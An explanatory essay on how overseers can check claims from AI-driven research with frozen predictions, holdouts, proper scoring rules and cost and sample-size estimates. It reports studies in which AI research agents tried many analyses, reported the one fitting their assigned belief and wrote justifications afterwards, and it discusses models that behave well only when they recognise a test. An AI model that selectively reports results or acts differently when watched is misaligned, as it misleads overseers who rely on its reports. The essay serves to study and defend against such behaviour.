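# Which research claims can be tested by predicting outcomes in advance

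## Prospective tests and the problem of checking fast automated research

In a prospective test of a research claim, someone commits to a prediction and a way of scoring it before they can know the result. First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians ran in February 2026, is a small example. It tested the claim that AI systems can now prove research-level results without looking up the answer. The organisers gave entrants a week to solve ten research problems, which they had kept unpublished so that the problems could not be in any AI system's training data. Each submitted proof amounted to a prediction that specialists would find it correct. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a Google DeepMind essay on AI agents in science, reports that the company's own system, Aletheia, had the best result, solving six of the ten.

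A *frozen prediction* is recorded with a time stamp so that its maker cannot change it after seeing the result. In First Proof, the deadline prevented such changes. The *outcome* is the measurement or event that decides the score, which in First Proof was the specialists' verdict on each proof. It need not lie in the future, as long as the person or system making the prediction cannot know it. A *blinded holdout* is existing data that someone keeps from the researcher, human or AI, until the scoring, such as the problem-setters' unpublished solutions in First Proof.

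An *overseer* is the person or body that decides whether to rely on a claim, for instance a funding agency or the head of a research group. The claims that concern us come from *automated research*, in which AI agents propose, run and write up studies with little human involvement in each step. (An agent is a language model with a goal and with tools, such as the ability to run code, for pursuing it.)

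Even First Proof took effort to score. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish in such cases without expert review.

### What such a test rules out, and what gets past it

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey from 2017–2018. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other to find no correlation. Both agents had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, such as which respondents to leave out or which other variables to adjust for. The first agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second found an effect of practically zero (p = 0.855).

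These agents were told which conclusions to reach. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, instead gave each agent only a short statement of belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Over ten rounds, each agent fitted 100 statistical models, then chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects. The average gap between them was 72% of the gap that an earlier study had found among 42 teams of human researchers using the same data. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that there was no relation to find.

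The agents logged everything, so we can see how this happened. In the first round, the two camps got nearly identical results. Their results diverged because of what they tried next, and diverged further when each picked its final model. The explanations came after the results. For example, two agents got similar negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated its estimate as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed its own to differences between countries and then adjusted for them.

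The agents chose their analysis after seeing what it yielded, reported one result in a hundred, and wrote their explanation to fit it. A prospective test prevents all of this. An agent may still try a hundred models on the old data, but it must submit one prediction before it sees the new data, and there is no particular reason to expect a model that fit the old data by chance to fit the new data. Writing down the question in advance is not enough. Miao and colleagues also ran a version in which they told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, and a similar gap appeared because the agents could still see how each choice of model changed the answer.

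A false claim can pass a prospective test by luck. Google DeepMind describes a trial on human liver cells in which two of the three drugs picked by its Co-Scientist agent worked, and neither of the two picked by a human expert did. If the five drugs had been divided at random, the agent's three would have included both working drugs 30% of the time. Testing more predictions, or ones that would probably fail if the claim were false, makes a lucky pass less likely. The overseer also needs to see every prediction, because a laboratory that fixes a thousand predictions in advance and mentions only the successes is still reporting selectively.

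A badly chosen *endpoint*, the exact quantity that a test measures, is a more difficult problem. Suppose the two vitamin D agents each froze their model and then scored it on next year's survey. Both could succeed, because a link that disappears once the analyst adjusts for income will probably disappear again next year under the same adjustment, and reappear without it. The test would show that both regressions are stable, but not whether vitamin D affects depression, which is presumably what the overseer wanted to know.

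A test is also weaker if parts of the answer have leaked to the system. When Co-Scientist was asked how certain superbugs spread resistance, its top-ranked explanation was one that José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had worked out but not yet published. However, the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same team on a closely related mechanism, and Penadés has said that the pieces of the answer were already in print, in different places. I think most readers would still find the match impressive, but it is weaker evidence than a clean blinded holdout would provide.

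### Why an overseer would want an outcome

An agent that carries out a study makes many choices that nobody watches. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes sessions in which an agent receives a dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate. Without human oversight, the agent then selects the variables, the model and the method of inference, and writes its report. Each session covers a single analysis, and a whole project, from the idea to the manuscript, may contain hundreds of such choices.

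An overseer could try to retrace an agent's steps, but the record is often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a particular run. Reading the final report carefully does not help much either. Miao and colleagues gave their agents' 160 analyses to an AI reviewer, which found no major methodological error in 86% of them. They also had human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics assess 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and 78% passed by majority, though the reviewers agreed with one another only modestly. Each analysis was defensible on its own. The problem was how the agent had selected it, and the reviewers could not see this because the summary they were given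 left out the other analyses it had run.

An overseer who can check a predicted outcome does not have to retrace each step of the research. If the prediction concerns the end result, any mistake large enough to matter will tend to make it fail, whether the mistake came from a bug, a bias or a deliberate choice. The overseer need not guess beforehand which of these to look for. However, a failed prediction gives little indication of where the mistake is, and a prediction can succeed even if the research contains two mistakes that cancel out.

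### Making claims has become cheaper than checking them

Scientists had reasons to like prospective tests long before there were AI agents, but more claims now need checking. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, explains the problem in economic terms. Peer review and citation never had to stop all bad work by themselves, because the expertise, data and time needed to produce a plausible paper acted as a rough filter. AI has removed much of that work, but anyone checking a paper still has to find its central claims, trace the evidence for each and recover the assumptions that the author left out. The next reader who wants to be sure has to repeat the process. The system copes only as long as the work of checking one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the research community's capacity.

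Ma's signs of strain include a rule that the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv adopted in October 2025, under which it accepts survey articles only after successful peer review. They also include a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews at a major AI conference. These facts are good evidence of volume but weaker evidence of how much work a check takes. For that, Ma relies on benchmarks in which automated checkers missed many of the errors in scientific manuscripts. The benchmark results are the part of the case most likely to become outdated, because models have improved quickly.

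Ma expects the imbalance to outlast better models, for two reasons. First, paper mills and careless authors can keep using cheap tools however good the best systems become. Second, a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checker still has to go through them one at a time. The second reason seems to me generally weaker. A generator also has to run once per paper, and if a reliable check cost a dollar, volume would hardly matter. The argument is strongest where a check needs something that more computing does not supply. Ma proposes a structured record of a paper's argument, called a blueprint, to make its reasoning easier to inspect, but accepts that reproducing empirical work needs separate treatment.

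Google DeepMind's essay is about those other needs. It draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by conjecture and refutation. It describes agents as "conjecture machines" that make conjectures abundant and easy to produce, while refutation stays slow because it depends on laboratories and institutions. An agent can suggest a gene to target to reverse the ageing of cells, but it cannot establish whether the idea works. Automated laboratories help in some fields, but they are expensive, and cell lines grow no faster in them. The essay concludes that the gap between ideas and validation is widening in most disciplines. It bases this on interviews with the company's own researchers and does not measure the gap. The company also has an interest in the public spending on laboratories that it recommends, though this does not affect the point about cell growth.

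### Where AI makes checking cheaper as well

Fa and Culjak acknowledge in their warning that agents can also check results. Researchers have always known that they should try to refute their own results, but each attempt took time that they could spend on the next paper. Agents can produce both analyses and attempted refutations with almost no effort, so there is less excuse for leaving the refutations out. Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a system that designs a sequence of such attempts for a given hypothesis and performed about as well as doctoral-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time. However, POPPER works on existing databases. More analysis of the vitamin D survey could expose a fragile result, and might well have done so here, but it cannot replace the experiment needed to separate cause from correlation.

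The reply is much stronger in software, where a programmer or an agent can run a candidate program against its tests within moments and discard it if it fails. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses such tests on a large scale. It generates many algorithms, keeps those that score best and creates new ones from them. When the same system searches for a catalyst, a chemist still has to make and measure its best candidate.

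Checking has become partly automatic in mathematics. Lean is a formal language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten results on long-standing problems with proofs in Lean. People still have to check that the formal version matches the mathematics, but as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, this means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

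In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced a far larger release on 6 October, a broad collection of results from an internal model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* counts 719 manuscripts in 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems given to the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 of computing. They also note that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. At the end of November Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put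 the formalised share at about 42%. It quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable but worries about the ones without a certificate. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, a familiar complaint about selective reporting.

A result that comes with a certificate still needs human checking. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a Lean proof in September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, so the harm is probably small, but a reader would have been wrong to treat the certificate as a guarantee of the paper.

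The reply therefore holds to the extent that a computer can check the claim against a fixed criterion. Testing a claim about patients or materials requires a measurement, which takes money and time. The overseer usually has a deadline, and an outcome that arrives in ten years can't inform a decision due next spring. Which claims have outcomes that can be measured soon enough and cheaply enough to guide that decision?

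## Turning a claim into a prediction that an outcome can settle

An overseer cannot estimate a test's cost or duration until someone has decided exactly what to measure. Most research claims leave that open. For example, "This training method makes models less deceptive" does not specify which models, how deception is measured or how large the effect is, so its supporters could accept almost any later result as consistent with it.

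To turn such a claim into a prediction, someone has to fix eight things before anyone can know the outcome: the population, the intervention or condition, the comparison, the endpoint, the threshold the endpoint must reach, the time window, the rule for scoring the forecast, and the result that would count against the claim.

### A worked example

Suppose a research agent developed the training method on two small language models, tried it on a public test of honesty and wrote up the claim. Here is one way to turn the claim into a prediction, using hypothetical numbers.

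| Step | What the prediction fixes | What it leaves out of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Six chat models from three developers, none of them used to develop the method | Much larger models and future ones |
| Intervention | The method with its published code and settings, applied once to each model | Variants that might work better |
| Comparison | A copy of each model after the same amount of ordinary training | Whether other methods reduce deception more |
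| Endpoint | Lie rate: the share of 500 unseen role-play scenarios in which the model contradicts an answer it gave when it had no reason to lie | Omissions, flattery, and deception spread over a long task |
| Threshold | Average lie rate at least 10 percentage points lower, with refusals up by no more than 5 points | Smaller improvements, and any single model on which the method backfires |
| Time window | Training and scoring within 30 days of freezing | Whether the effect survives later training |
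| Scoring rule | Brier score on a stated probability of 80% | How far the result lay from the threshold |
| Result against the claim | Any other result, provided that the test itself worked | The reason for the failure |

The comparison needs an equally trained copy because almost any further training changes how a model behaves. If the team used the original model instead, it could not tell the effect of its method from the effect of extra training.

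To measure the lie rate, the tester asks each factual question twice, once in a neutral setting and once in a role play where a lie would help, such as selling a used car. The limit on refusals is needed because a model that refuses to answer tells no lies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) says researchers should decide in advance how to handle refusals, since excluding them can give a quite different result from retrying them or counting them as answers. If another language model judges which answers contradict each other, the team also has to choose that model's version and instructions in advance.

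Scores need to be described more exactly than they usually are. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the statement that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The number is actually GPT-5's accuracy on the advanced problems in a version called MATH-500. In the paper's survey of public results for 5,816 models, 96.5% of the reported combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score.

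The scenarios also have to be new, so an outsider writes them after the team has finished the method and keeps them as a blinded holdout. The public honesty test would not work, because the agent may have kept whichever version of the method happened to do well on that test.

If the prediction succeeds, the overseer knows that one recipe reduced one kind of lie on six models. To support the original claim, they must still argue that models which lie less in role plays also deceive less in other ways, and that other models resemble these six. The test gives no direct evidence for either step. Most of the gap between the prediction and the original claim comes from the endpoint (lies in role plays) and the population (six models), and a team with more money could narrow it by adding measures and models.

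### Where to put the threshold

Whether a prediction passes can depend on where its threshold is set. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six AI models read recent papers on language processing and propose 415 small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the model named a statistic and a threshold in advance. Four sets of proposals included the same hypothesis, that a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three of the experiments testing it passed with a threshold of 5 percentage points, and the fourth failed with a threshold of 8, although all three reviewers, who were also language models, read all four results as support for the hypothesis.

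This also makes pass rates a poor way to compare researchers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the whole margin of error to clear the threshold, while the other models required only the estimate to clear it. The two GPT models' predictions came true in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Kanke's reviewers also found informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, in half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold, while a fifth of those that passed left the question open.

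A sensible threshold is the smallest effect that would change the overseer's decision. In the example, ten points should be the smallest improvement for which the overseer would adopt the method. If the lie rate falls from 40% to 33%, the prediction fails, although the method probably has some effect. The team should publish the seven-point drop along with the failed prediction.

### Scoring the forecast

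The team also states how likely it thinks the predicted event is, and the Brier score measures how good that forecast was. The score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A team that said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best (lowest) score when they state what they believe. Suppose the team believes its chances are 70%. If it reports 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it exaggerates to 90%, it expects 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and hedging at 50% also gives 0.25. Scoring by the distance between p and o, without squaring it, would reward exaggeration, since the team would expect 0.42 for an honest 70% and only 0.30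 for claiming certainty.

A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so an overseer should average the scores of many forecasts and compare the result with a simple baseline. In Kanke's study, 37% of the predicted events happened. A baseline that used the success rate from the other papers as its forecast for every experiment scored 0.240, while the agents that had designed the experiments scored 0.192 (lower is better). The agents had some foresight but were still far from knowing what their experiments would show.

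A yes-or-no forecast ignores how large the effect was. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a proper scoring rule for ranges. The forecaster gives a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose one team predicts that the lie rate will fall by 5 to 20 points and another predicts 8 to 14. If it falls by 10, the first team scores 15 and the second scores 6. If it falls by 7, the first team still scores 15, but the second scores 6 + 10 × 1 = 16 because the result is 1 point outside its range.

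### Freezing the plan, and checking that a result could meet it

A frozen plan has to cover more than the hypothesis. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to drift towards a number one has seen, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. The results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse, depending on the combination. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to register exact model versions and the full text of every prompt, and to disclose their trial runs. Disclosure matters because a team that has already run its test many times on the same scenarios has a fairly good idea of what the next run will show.

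The usual way to freeze a plan is to save it in a version-controlled repository and publish its hash, a short code computed from the file. Any change to the file changes the hash. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) prints the hash of a plan frozen on 26 October 2026, but states that only a private repository recorded the time. A reader can confirm that a copy of the plan is unaltered, but has to trust the authors about when they wrote it. An overseer should insist that an outside party record the time. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the software will not start the experiment unless the plan is identical to the saved version. Under that plan, any result counts as "not supported" unless it is statistically significant in the predicted direction.

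Researchers sometimes find a mistake after freezing their plan. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) records one such correction, made before any experimental data and based only on pilot measurements reserved for the purpose. Such corrections do little harm if the old version stays on record. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) keeps every version of its plan in full. Seven of its fourteen frozen predictions held, four failed and three were split, so even careful freezing does not guarantee a clear verdict.

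Before freezing a criterion, someone should also check that a result could meet it. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) learned this from their own experiment in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*. A small language model proposed rules for scheduling factory jobs and for assigning computing tasks from vehicles to roadside stations. An automatic checker then filtered the proposals at a weak, standard or strict level. Chen and colleagues predicted that the model's advantage over random proposals would grow at each step up in strictness. However, the weak and standard checkers picked the same proposal in all 100 scheduling trials and 99 of 100 vehicle trials. Identical picks get identical scores, so the predicted increase from weak to standard could not appear in scheduling, even if better checking does help.

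The cause lay in the scoring. In the scheduling task, a rule that produced an impossible schedule scored minus one billion. The weak checker let such rules through, but they never came out on top. (The main finding, that stricter checking did not improve the discoveries, does not depend on this flaw, because the direct comparison of strict with weak failed as well.)

The deception example could fail in the same way. If ordinary models lie in only 8% of the scenarios, no method can lower the rate by ten percentage points. Before freezing the plan, the team can check for this problem by running its scoring program on invented results for a perfect method and a useless one, with ordinary models lying in anywhere from 5% to 60% of the scenarios. If the perfect method ever fails or the useless one ever passes, the criterion needs changing.

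### How much survives, by kind of claim

A claim about performance loses the least when turned into a prediction. "This program solves at least 90% of problems of this type" already contains an endpoint and a threshold, so the tester mainly has to find new problems. A claim about the size of an effect also needs a comparison, and a range instead of a threshold. "The method cuts lying by 12 points" might become a forecast of 8 to 16 points. The size will depend on the models, the amount of training and how tempting the scenarios are, so a correct forecast for these six models may be wrong elsewhere.

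One clear failure refutes a universal claim, such as "the method works on every model", but no number of successes can confirm it, because nobody can test models that don't exist yet. Testers can weaken it to a claim about a sample, for instance that the method works on at least nine of ten models drawn at random from a published list. The random draw matters because, as Vaccaro points out, a researcher could choose three model families that happen to show anchoring and present the result as a general finding. Testers can also pay an outsider to look for a counterexample within a fixed number of attempts. A skilled person's failure to find one is probably better evidence than a run of successes on convenient cases.

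A prediction of no effect should name a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter, and succeed only if the whole confidence interval lies inside that margin. People often treat a result that is not statistically significant as proof of no difference, but a small or noisy study will nearly always produce such a result. Ning and colleagues set a margin of 0.010 in either direction when they tested whether two kinds of explanation led to equally good forecasts. The difference in interval score was 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.014. Many researchers would have reported no difference because the interval includes zero. Ning and colleagues reported that they had not shown the two to be equivalent, because the interval extended beyond the margin.

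### Claims about mechanisms

A claim about a mechanism explains why something happens, and a correct prediction supports it over a rival mechanism only if the rival makes the predicted outcome less likely. Suppose a team believes its method works by making the model value honesty. A rival explanation is that the model has learned to recognise role-play tests and behave well in them. Both predict a lower lie rate in role plays. If the favoured mechanism makes that result 90% likely and the rival makes it 80% likely, seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. A better test would place the temptation to lie in ordinary office work that doesn't look like a test. If the favoured mechanism still makes a lower lie rate 90% likely there, but the rival makes it only 30% likely, the result triples the odds.

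Agents often make predictions that do not discriminate in this way. In one part of Ning and colleagues' study, agents proposed changes to small machine-learning models and explained why each should work. They made 111 explicit predictions about the direction of the effect, and in 109 of them they predicted that the change would help. The 111 predictions were right 58.6% of the time. Someone who always predicted an improvement, without seeing the explanations, would have been right 57.7% of the time.

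A prediction follows from a hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instruments work. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which. This is called the *Duhem–Quine problem*, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who later extended the point to knowledge in general. If the lie rate does not fall, the team can say that the training run had a bug, that the judging model misread sarcasm, or that the scenarios were not tempting enough. Each explanation may be true, but a team that can always find another never has to give up its claim.

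The practical reply is to list the auxiliary assumptions in advance and test them separately. As a rough illustration, suppose the overseer gives the claim a 50% chance of being true, and the prediction succeeds exactly when the claim and the auxiliaries are all true. If the overseer is only 60% sure of the auxiliaries, a failed prediction lowers the claim's chance to 29%. If separate tests have raised that confidence to 95%, the same failure lowers the claim's chance to 5%.

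In the deception example, people could label 100 transcripts to see whether the judging model agrees with them, and the plan could require that ordinary models lie in at least 20% of the scenarios. If either check fails, the test does not count for or against the claim. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during training, follows this practice by marking each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. An unscoreable prediction can never be changed to a pass or a failure later. *What Does a Harness Repair?* also lists "premise not met" in advance as a possible result.

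Nobody can list every auxiliary assumption, and each check has auxiliary assumptions of its own. A team could also call a test "unscoreable" because the result is unwelcome. The team should therefore run the checks before anyone sees the main result, and the overseer should count how often the team's tests are unscoreable. These steps rule out most of the excuses, though they do not solve the logical problem.

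### Do explanations improve forecasts?

A good explanation from an agent should help someone predict what the experiment will show. Ning and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by giving a language model a description of an experiment and asking it to forecast the result. In a second condition, the forecaster also saw the agent's explanation of why the planned change should work. In a third, it saw an explanation written for a different case instead. *Predictive credit* is the forecaster's error with the description alone minus its error with the right explanation. The third condition shows whether any gain comes from that explanation in particular or whether any plausible text would produce it.

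The study covered 336 cases. In 120, the agents changed small models in a controlled setting. Another 72 involved models that predict how chemicals behave in twelve toxicity tests, and 144 used 24 public datasets. The researchers finalized the explanations and forecasts before they looked at the outcomes.

The results did not confirm that the explanations improved prediction. In the toxicity cases, the average error was 0.0206 with the description alone, 0.0204 with the right explanation and 0.0202 with the wrong one. On the public datasets, the right explanation raised the average error from 0.084 to 0.092, though the confidence interval for the change included zero. In the controlled cases, the explanations led the forecaster to roughly double the width of its predicted accuracy ranges, from 4.6 to 9.4 points, but the share of results inside them rose only from 59% to 61%.

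The explanations did make the forecaster more consistent. In the toxicity cases, the gap between two forecasts of the same experiment shrank by 64.5% with the right explanation and by 59.1% with the wrong one. An overseer who asked an AI system twice and got the same answer might think the system was reliable, when it had only taken the same number from the text both times.

A positive control suggests that the method can detect a useful explanation. In 40 extra tasks, the researchers themselves wrote notes indicating whether the underlying relationship was a straight line or a curve. The average error fell from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points with a true note and rose to 8.2 with a false one. However, these notes nearly gave away the answer, so the control does not show that the forecaster could have used a subtler explanation.

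The negative result has other limits. Only one of the three frozen decision rules tested directly for predictive value. The rule for the toxicity cases tested whether explanations did harm, and the rule for the public datasets combined several requirements. In both of those settings, the "wrong" explanation usually came from an experiment with the same change and the same data but a different random seed, so it may have been nearly right. On the public datasets, more than half of the structured explanations were empty when they reached the forecaster, although a follow-up that supplied the full text found no clear gain either. Without an explanation, the forecaster there did no better than always predicting no change, so the weakness may lie in the forecaster rather than the explanations. All the forecasts came from one model family, DeepSeek V4, and all the experiments were computational.

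Kanke's results support the same conclusion, though. Agents that had searched the literature and designed the experiments themselves did not forecast the results measurably better than a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the original paper and the registered predictions. For now, an overseer has little reason to trust a forecast more because it comes with a detailed explanation.

Ning and colleagues also found that agents rarely make testable predictions unless asked. They checked each of the controlled proposals for six elements, including a numerical forecast and a result that would refute the idea. None of the 60 ordinary proposals contained all six. When agents were asked for them on a form, 59 of 60 proposals did, but the predicted directions were no more accurate. Asking for a testable prediction takes little effort and makes a claim easier to check, but it does not make the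 claim more likely to be true.

### Rating how verifiable an idea is

An overseer with hundreds of proposals may want to know which ones a test could settle before working out a detailed prediction for each. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate research proposals from 1 to 5 on twelve scales, including verification feasibility. A proposal scores 1 if credible verification is essentially impossible, for example because nobody could observe the outcome. It scores 2 if only indirect or unreliable evidence is available, and 3 if a preliminary test is possible but has limited controls or measurements. A 4 requires a clear procedure with baselines and suitable measures, and a 5 requires a plan that can also rule out alternative explanations. A separate scale, testability, rates whether the claim itself is clear enough to refute.

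On this scale, the claim "this training method makes models less deceptive" would get a 1 or a 2. The version in the table would probably get a 4, and would need something like the disguised office scenarios to reach 5.

The ratings are less useful for ranking good proposals. Eight research systems built on the same model averaged between 4.64 and 5.00 for verification feasibility, so the ratings barely separated them. A weak model, Llama 4 Scout, scored much lower, averaging 1.70. The high scores may be partly because every system had to fill in a form with fields for baselines and success criteria, which a capable model can do convincingly. Zhou and colleagues compared their novelty ratings with human reviewers' comments, but they had no such comparison for verifiability. Their proposals all came from machine learning, where most experiments run on a computer.

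A sound plan can still produce an outcome that settles nothing. In Kanke's study, experiments from the small model GPT-6 Luna were sound as often as those from GPT-6.1 Sol, but reviewers found the evidence informative in only 38% of Luna's experiments, compared with 74% of Sol's. Verification feasibility leaves out money and time, which Zhou and colleagues rate separately against a fixed budget of 200 GPU hours and eight weeks. A proposal can therefore score 5 for verification feasibility even if the test would take more money or time than anyone has.

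## How to work out the cost and delay of a test

Once a team has decided exactly what to predict, two short formulas give a rough estimate of how long the test will take and what it will cost:

Time = setup + n/r + L + scoring

Cost = fixed cost + n × cost per outcome

A *trial* here means whatever produces one outcome, such as a training run, a well on a laboratory plate or a patient. If the test needs n outcomes and the tester can start r trials per hour, day or month, starting them all takes n/r. After starting the last trial, the tester still has to wait L, the *latency* between starting a trial and being able to read its outcome. Setup is the time before the first trial, for instance to write code, order materials or get ethical approval. Scoring is the time after the last outcome. The fixed cost is whatever the tester pays regardless of n.

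*Evaluating the impact of outcome delay* (Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason, 2023) uses a sum of the same form for medical trials. A trial's expected duration is the time needed to recruit the patients plus the delay before a patient's outcome.

### Three tests with a hundred outcomes

The table applies the formulas to three imaginary tests, each with n = 100. The figures are illustrative, since real prices and durations vary widely.

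| | Half-hour training runs on ten processors | One plate of assays | Patients followed for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 8 hours | 14 days | 9 months |
| Starting all trials (n/r) | 5 hours, at 20 per hour | 1 day, at 100 per day | 10 months, at 10 per month |
| Latency (L) | 0.5 hours | 3 days | 24 months |
| Scoring | 0.5 hours | 1 day | 2 months |
| Total time | 14 hours | 19 days | 45 months |
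| Total time if r were ten times higher | 9.5 hours | about 18 days | 36 months |
| Fixed cost | $500 | $3,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost per outcome | $1 | $10 | $10,000 |
| Total cost | $600 | $4,000 | $1.5 million |

Extra money mostly raises r, since a team can rent more processors or a sponsor can open more clinics. In the patient trial, ten times as many clinics would cut recruitment from ten months to one, but the whole test would still take three years because setup, latency and scoring take 35 months however quickly patients enroll.

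Spending more money can sometimes shorten the delay, for example by splitting one training run across several processors, but it cannot make cells divide faster or a disease progress sooner. The tester can instead choose a *surrogate endpoint*, a quantity measured early in place of the later outcome that matters, but that changes what the test is about.

The formula also assumes that trials can run side by side. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the delays add up. Ten successive rounds of a three-day assay take a month, however many plates the laboratory can run at once.

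### How many outcomes a test needs

The number of trials needed depends mainly on how small a difference the test must detect. Suppose a new method succeeds 75% of the time and the old one 70%, and the tester tries each method n times. The difference between the two observed success rates will vary by chance, with a standard error of √[(0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30)/n], or √(0.3975/n).

If the methods are equally good, the tester wants to report a difference in either direction only 5% of the time, so they ignore any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. If the new method really is five points better, the tester wants to detect this 80% of the time, a probability called the *power* of the test. In a bell curve, 80% of results lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre, so the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The standard error is √(0.3975/n),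 so 0.05 = 2.80 × √(0.3975/n). This gives n = 0.3975 × (2.80/0.05)², or about 1,250 trials per arm and 2,500 in total.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small improvements take many trials to confirm. Telling 80% from 70% takes about 290 trials per arm, while telling 71% from 70% takes about 33,000. The 100 outcomes in the table would allow only 50 per arm, enough to detect a rise from 70% to about 91%.

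With 2,500 outcomes, the training runs in the table would take between five and six days and cost $3,000. The patient trial would cost $25.5 million and take almost 24 years at the original recruitment rate. Using the extra clinics to recruit ten times faster would cut the time to five years.

These calculations count independent outcomes. In the deception test described earlier, six models answer 500 scenarios each, but the 3,000 answers are not fully independent because answers from the same model tend to resemble one another. A standard correction divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per model and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same model. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 3,000 answers are equivalent to about 115 independent ones for estimating how often models of this kind lie. Making that estimate much more precise would require more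 models, because more scenarios would add very few independent outcomes.

Claims that something almost never fails need a different calculation. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs to run enough trials without a failure to bring this chance down to 5%, which is about 3/p trials. This is called the *rule of three*, where 3 is the rounded natural logarithm of 20. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 20 trials per hour, that is about two months of computing.

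A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. The tester could plan to allow one failure, but would then need about 47,000 trials.

Small samples limit what a test can certify. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a system that accepts some of a medical AI agent's answers without human review. Before use, a test on 300 local cases must establish with 95% confidence that the accepted answers meet a target pass rate. The system could meet a 95% target in both groups of patients studied. With a 98% target, it fell back on having every answer reviewed 85.5% and 88.5% of the time, because the higher target leaves less room for error. If the system accepts 150 of the 300 cases,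 a 95% target allows three wrong answers and a 98% target allows none.

### Stopping early

A tester who looks at outcomes as they arrive can often stop well before reaching the planned n. The classic method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the old method succeeds 70% of the time, and the claim is that the new one succeeds 75% of the time. The tester starts with a ratio of 1. Each success is more likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.75/0.70, or about 1.07. Each failure multiplies it by 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83. The tester accepts the claim if the ratio climbs to 32 and rejects it if the ratio falls to about 0.2. These limits come from allowing a 2.5% chance of accepting a false claim and a 20% chance of rejecting a true one.

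In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculated how much a sequential test saves compared with a fixed sample. If the two kinds of error have the same limit, the average saving is always between 36% and 75%, and it is 51% when both limits are 5%. A saving as high as 74% would require error limits of about 2 in 10⁴⁰.

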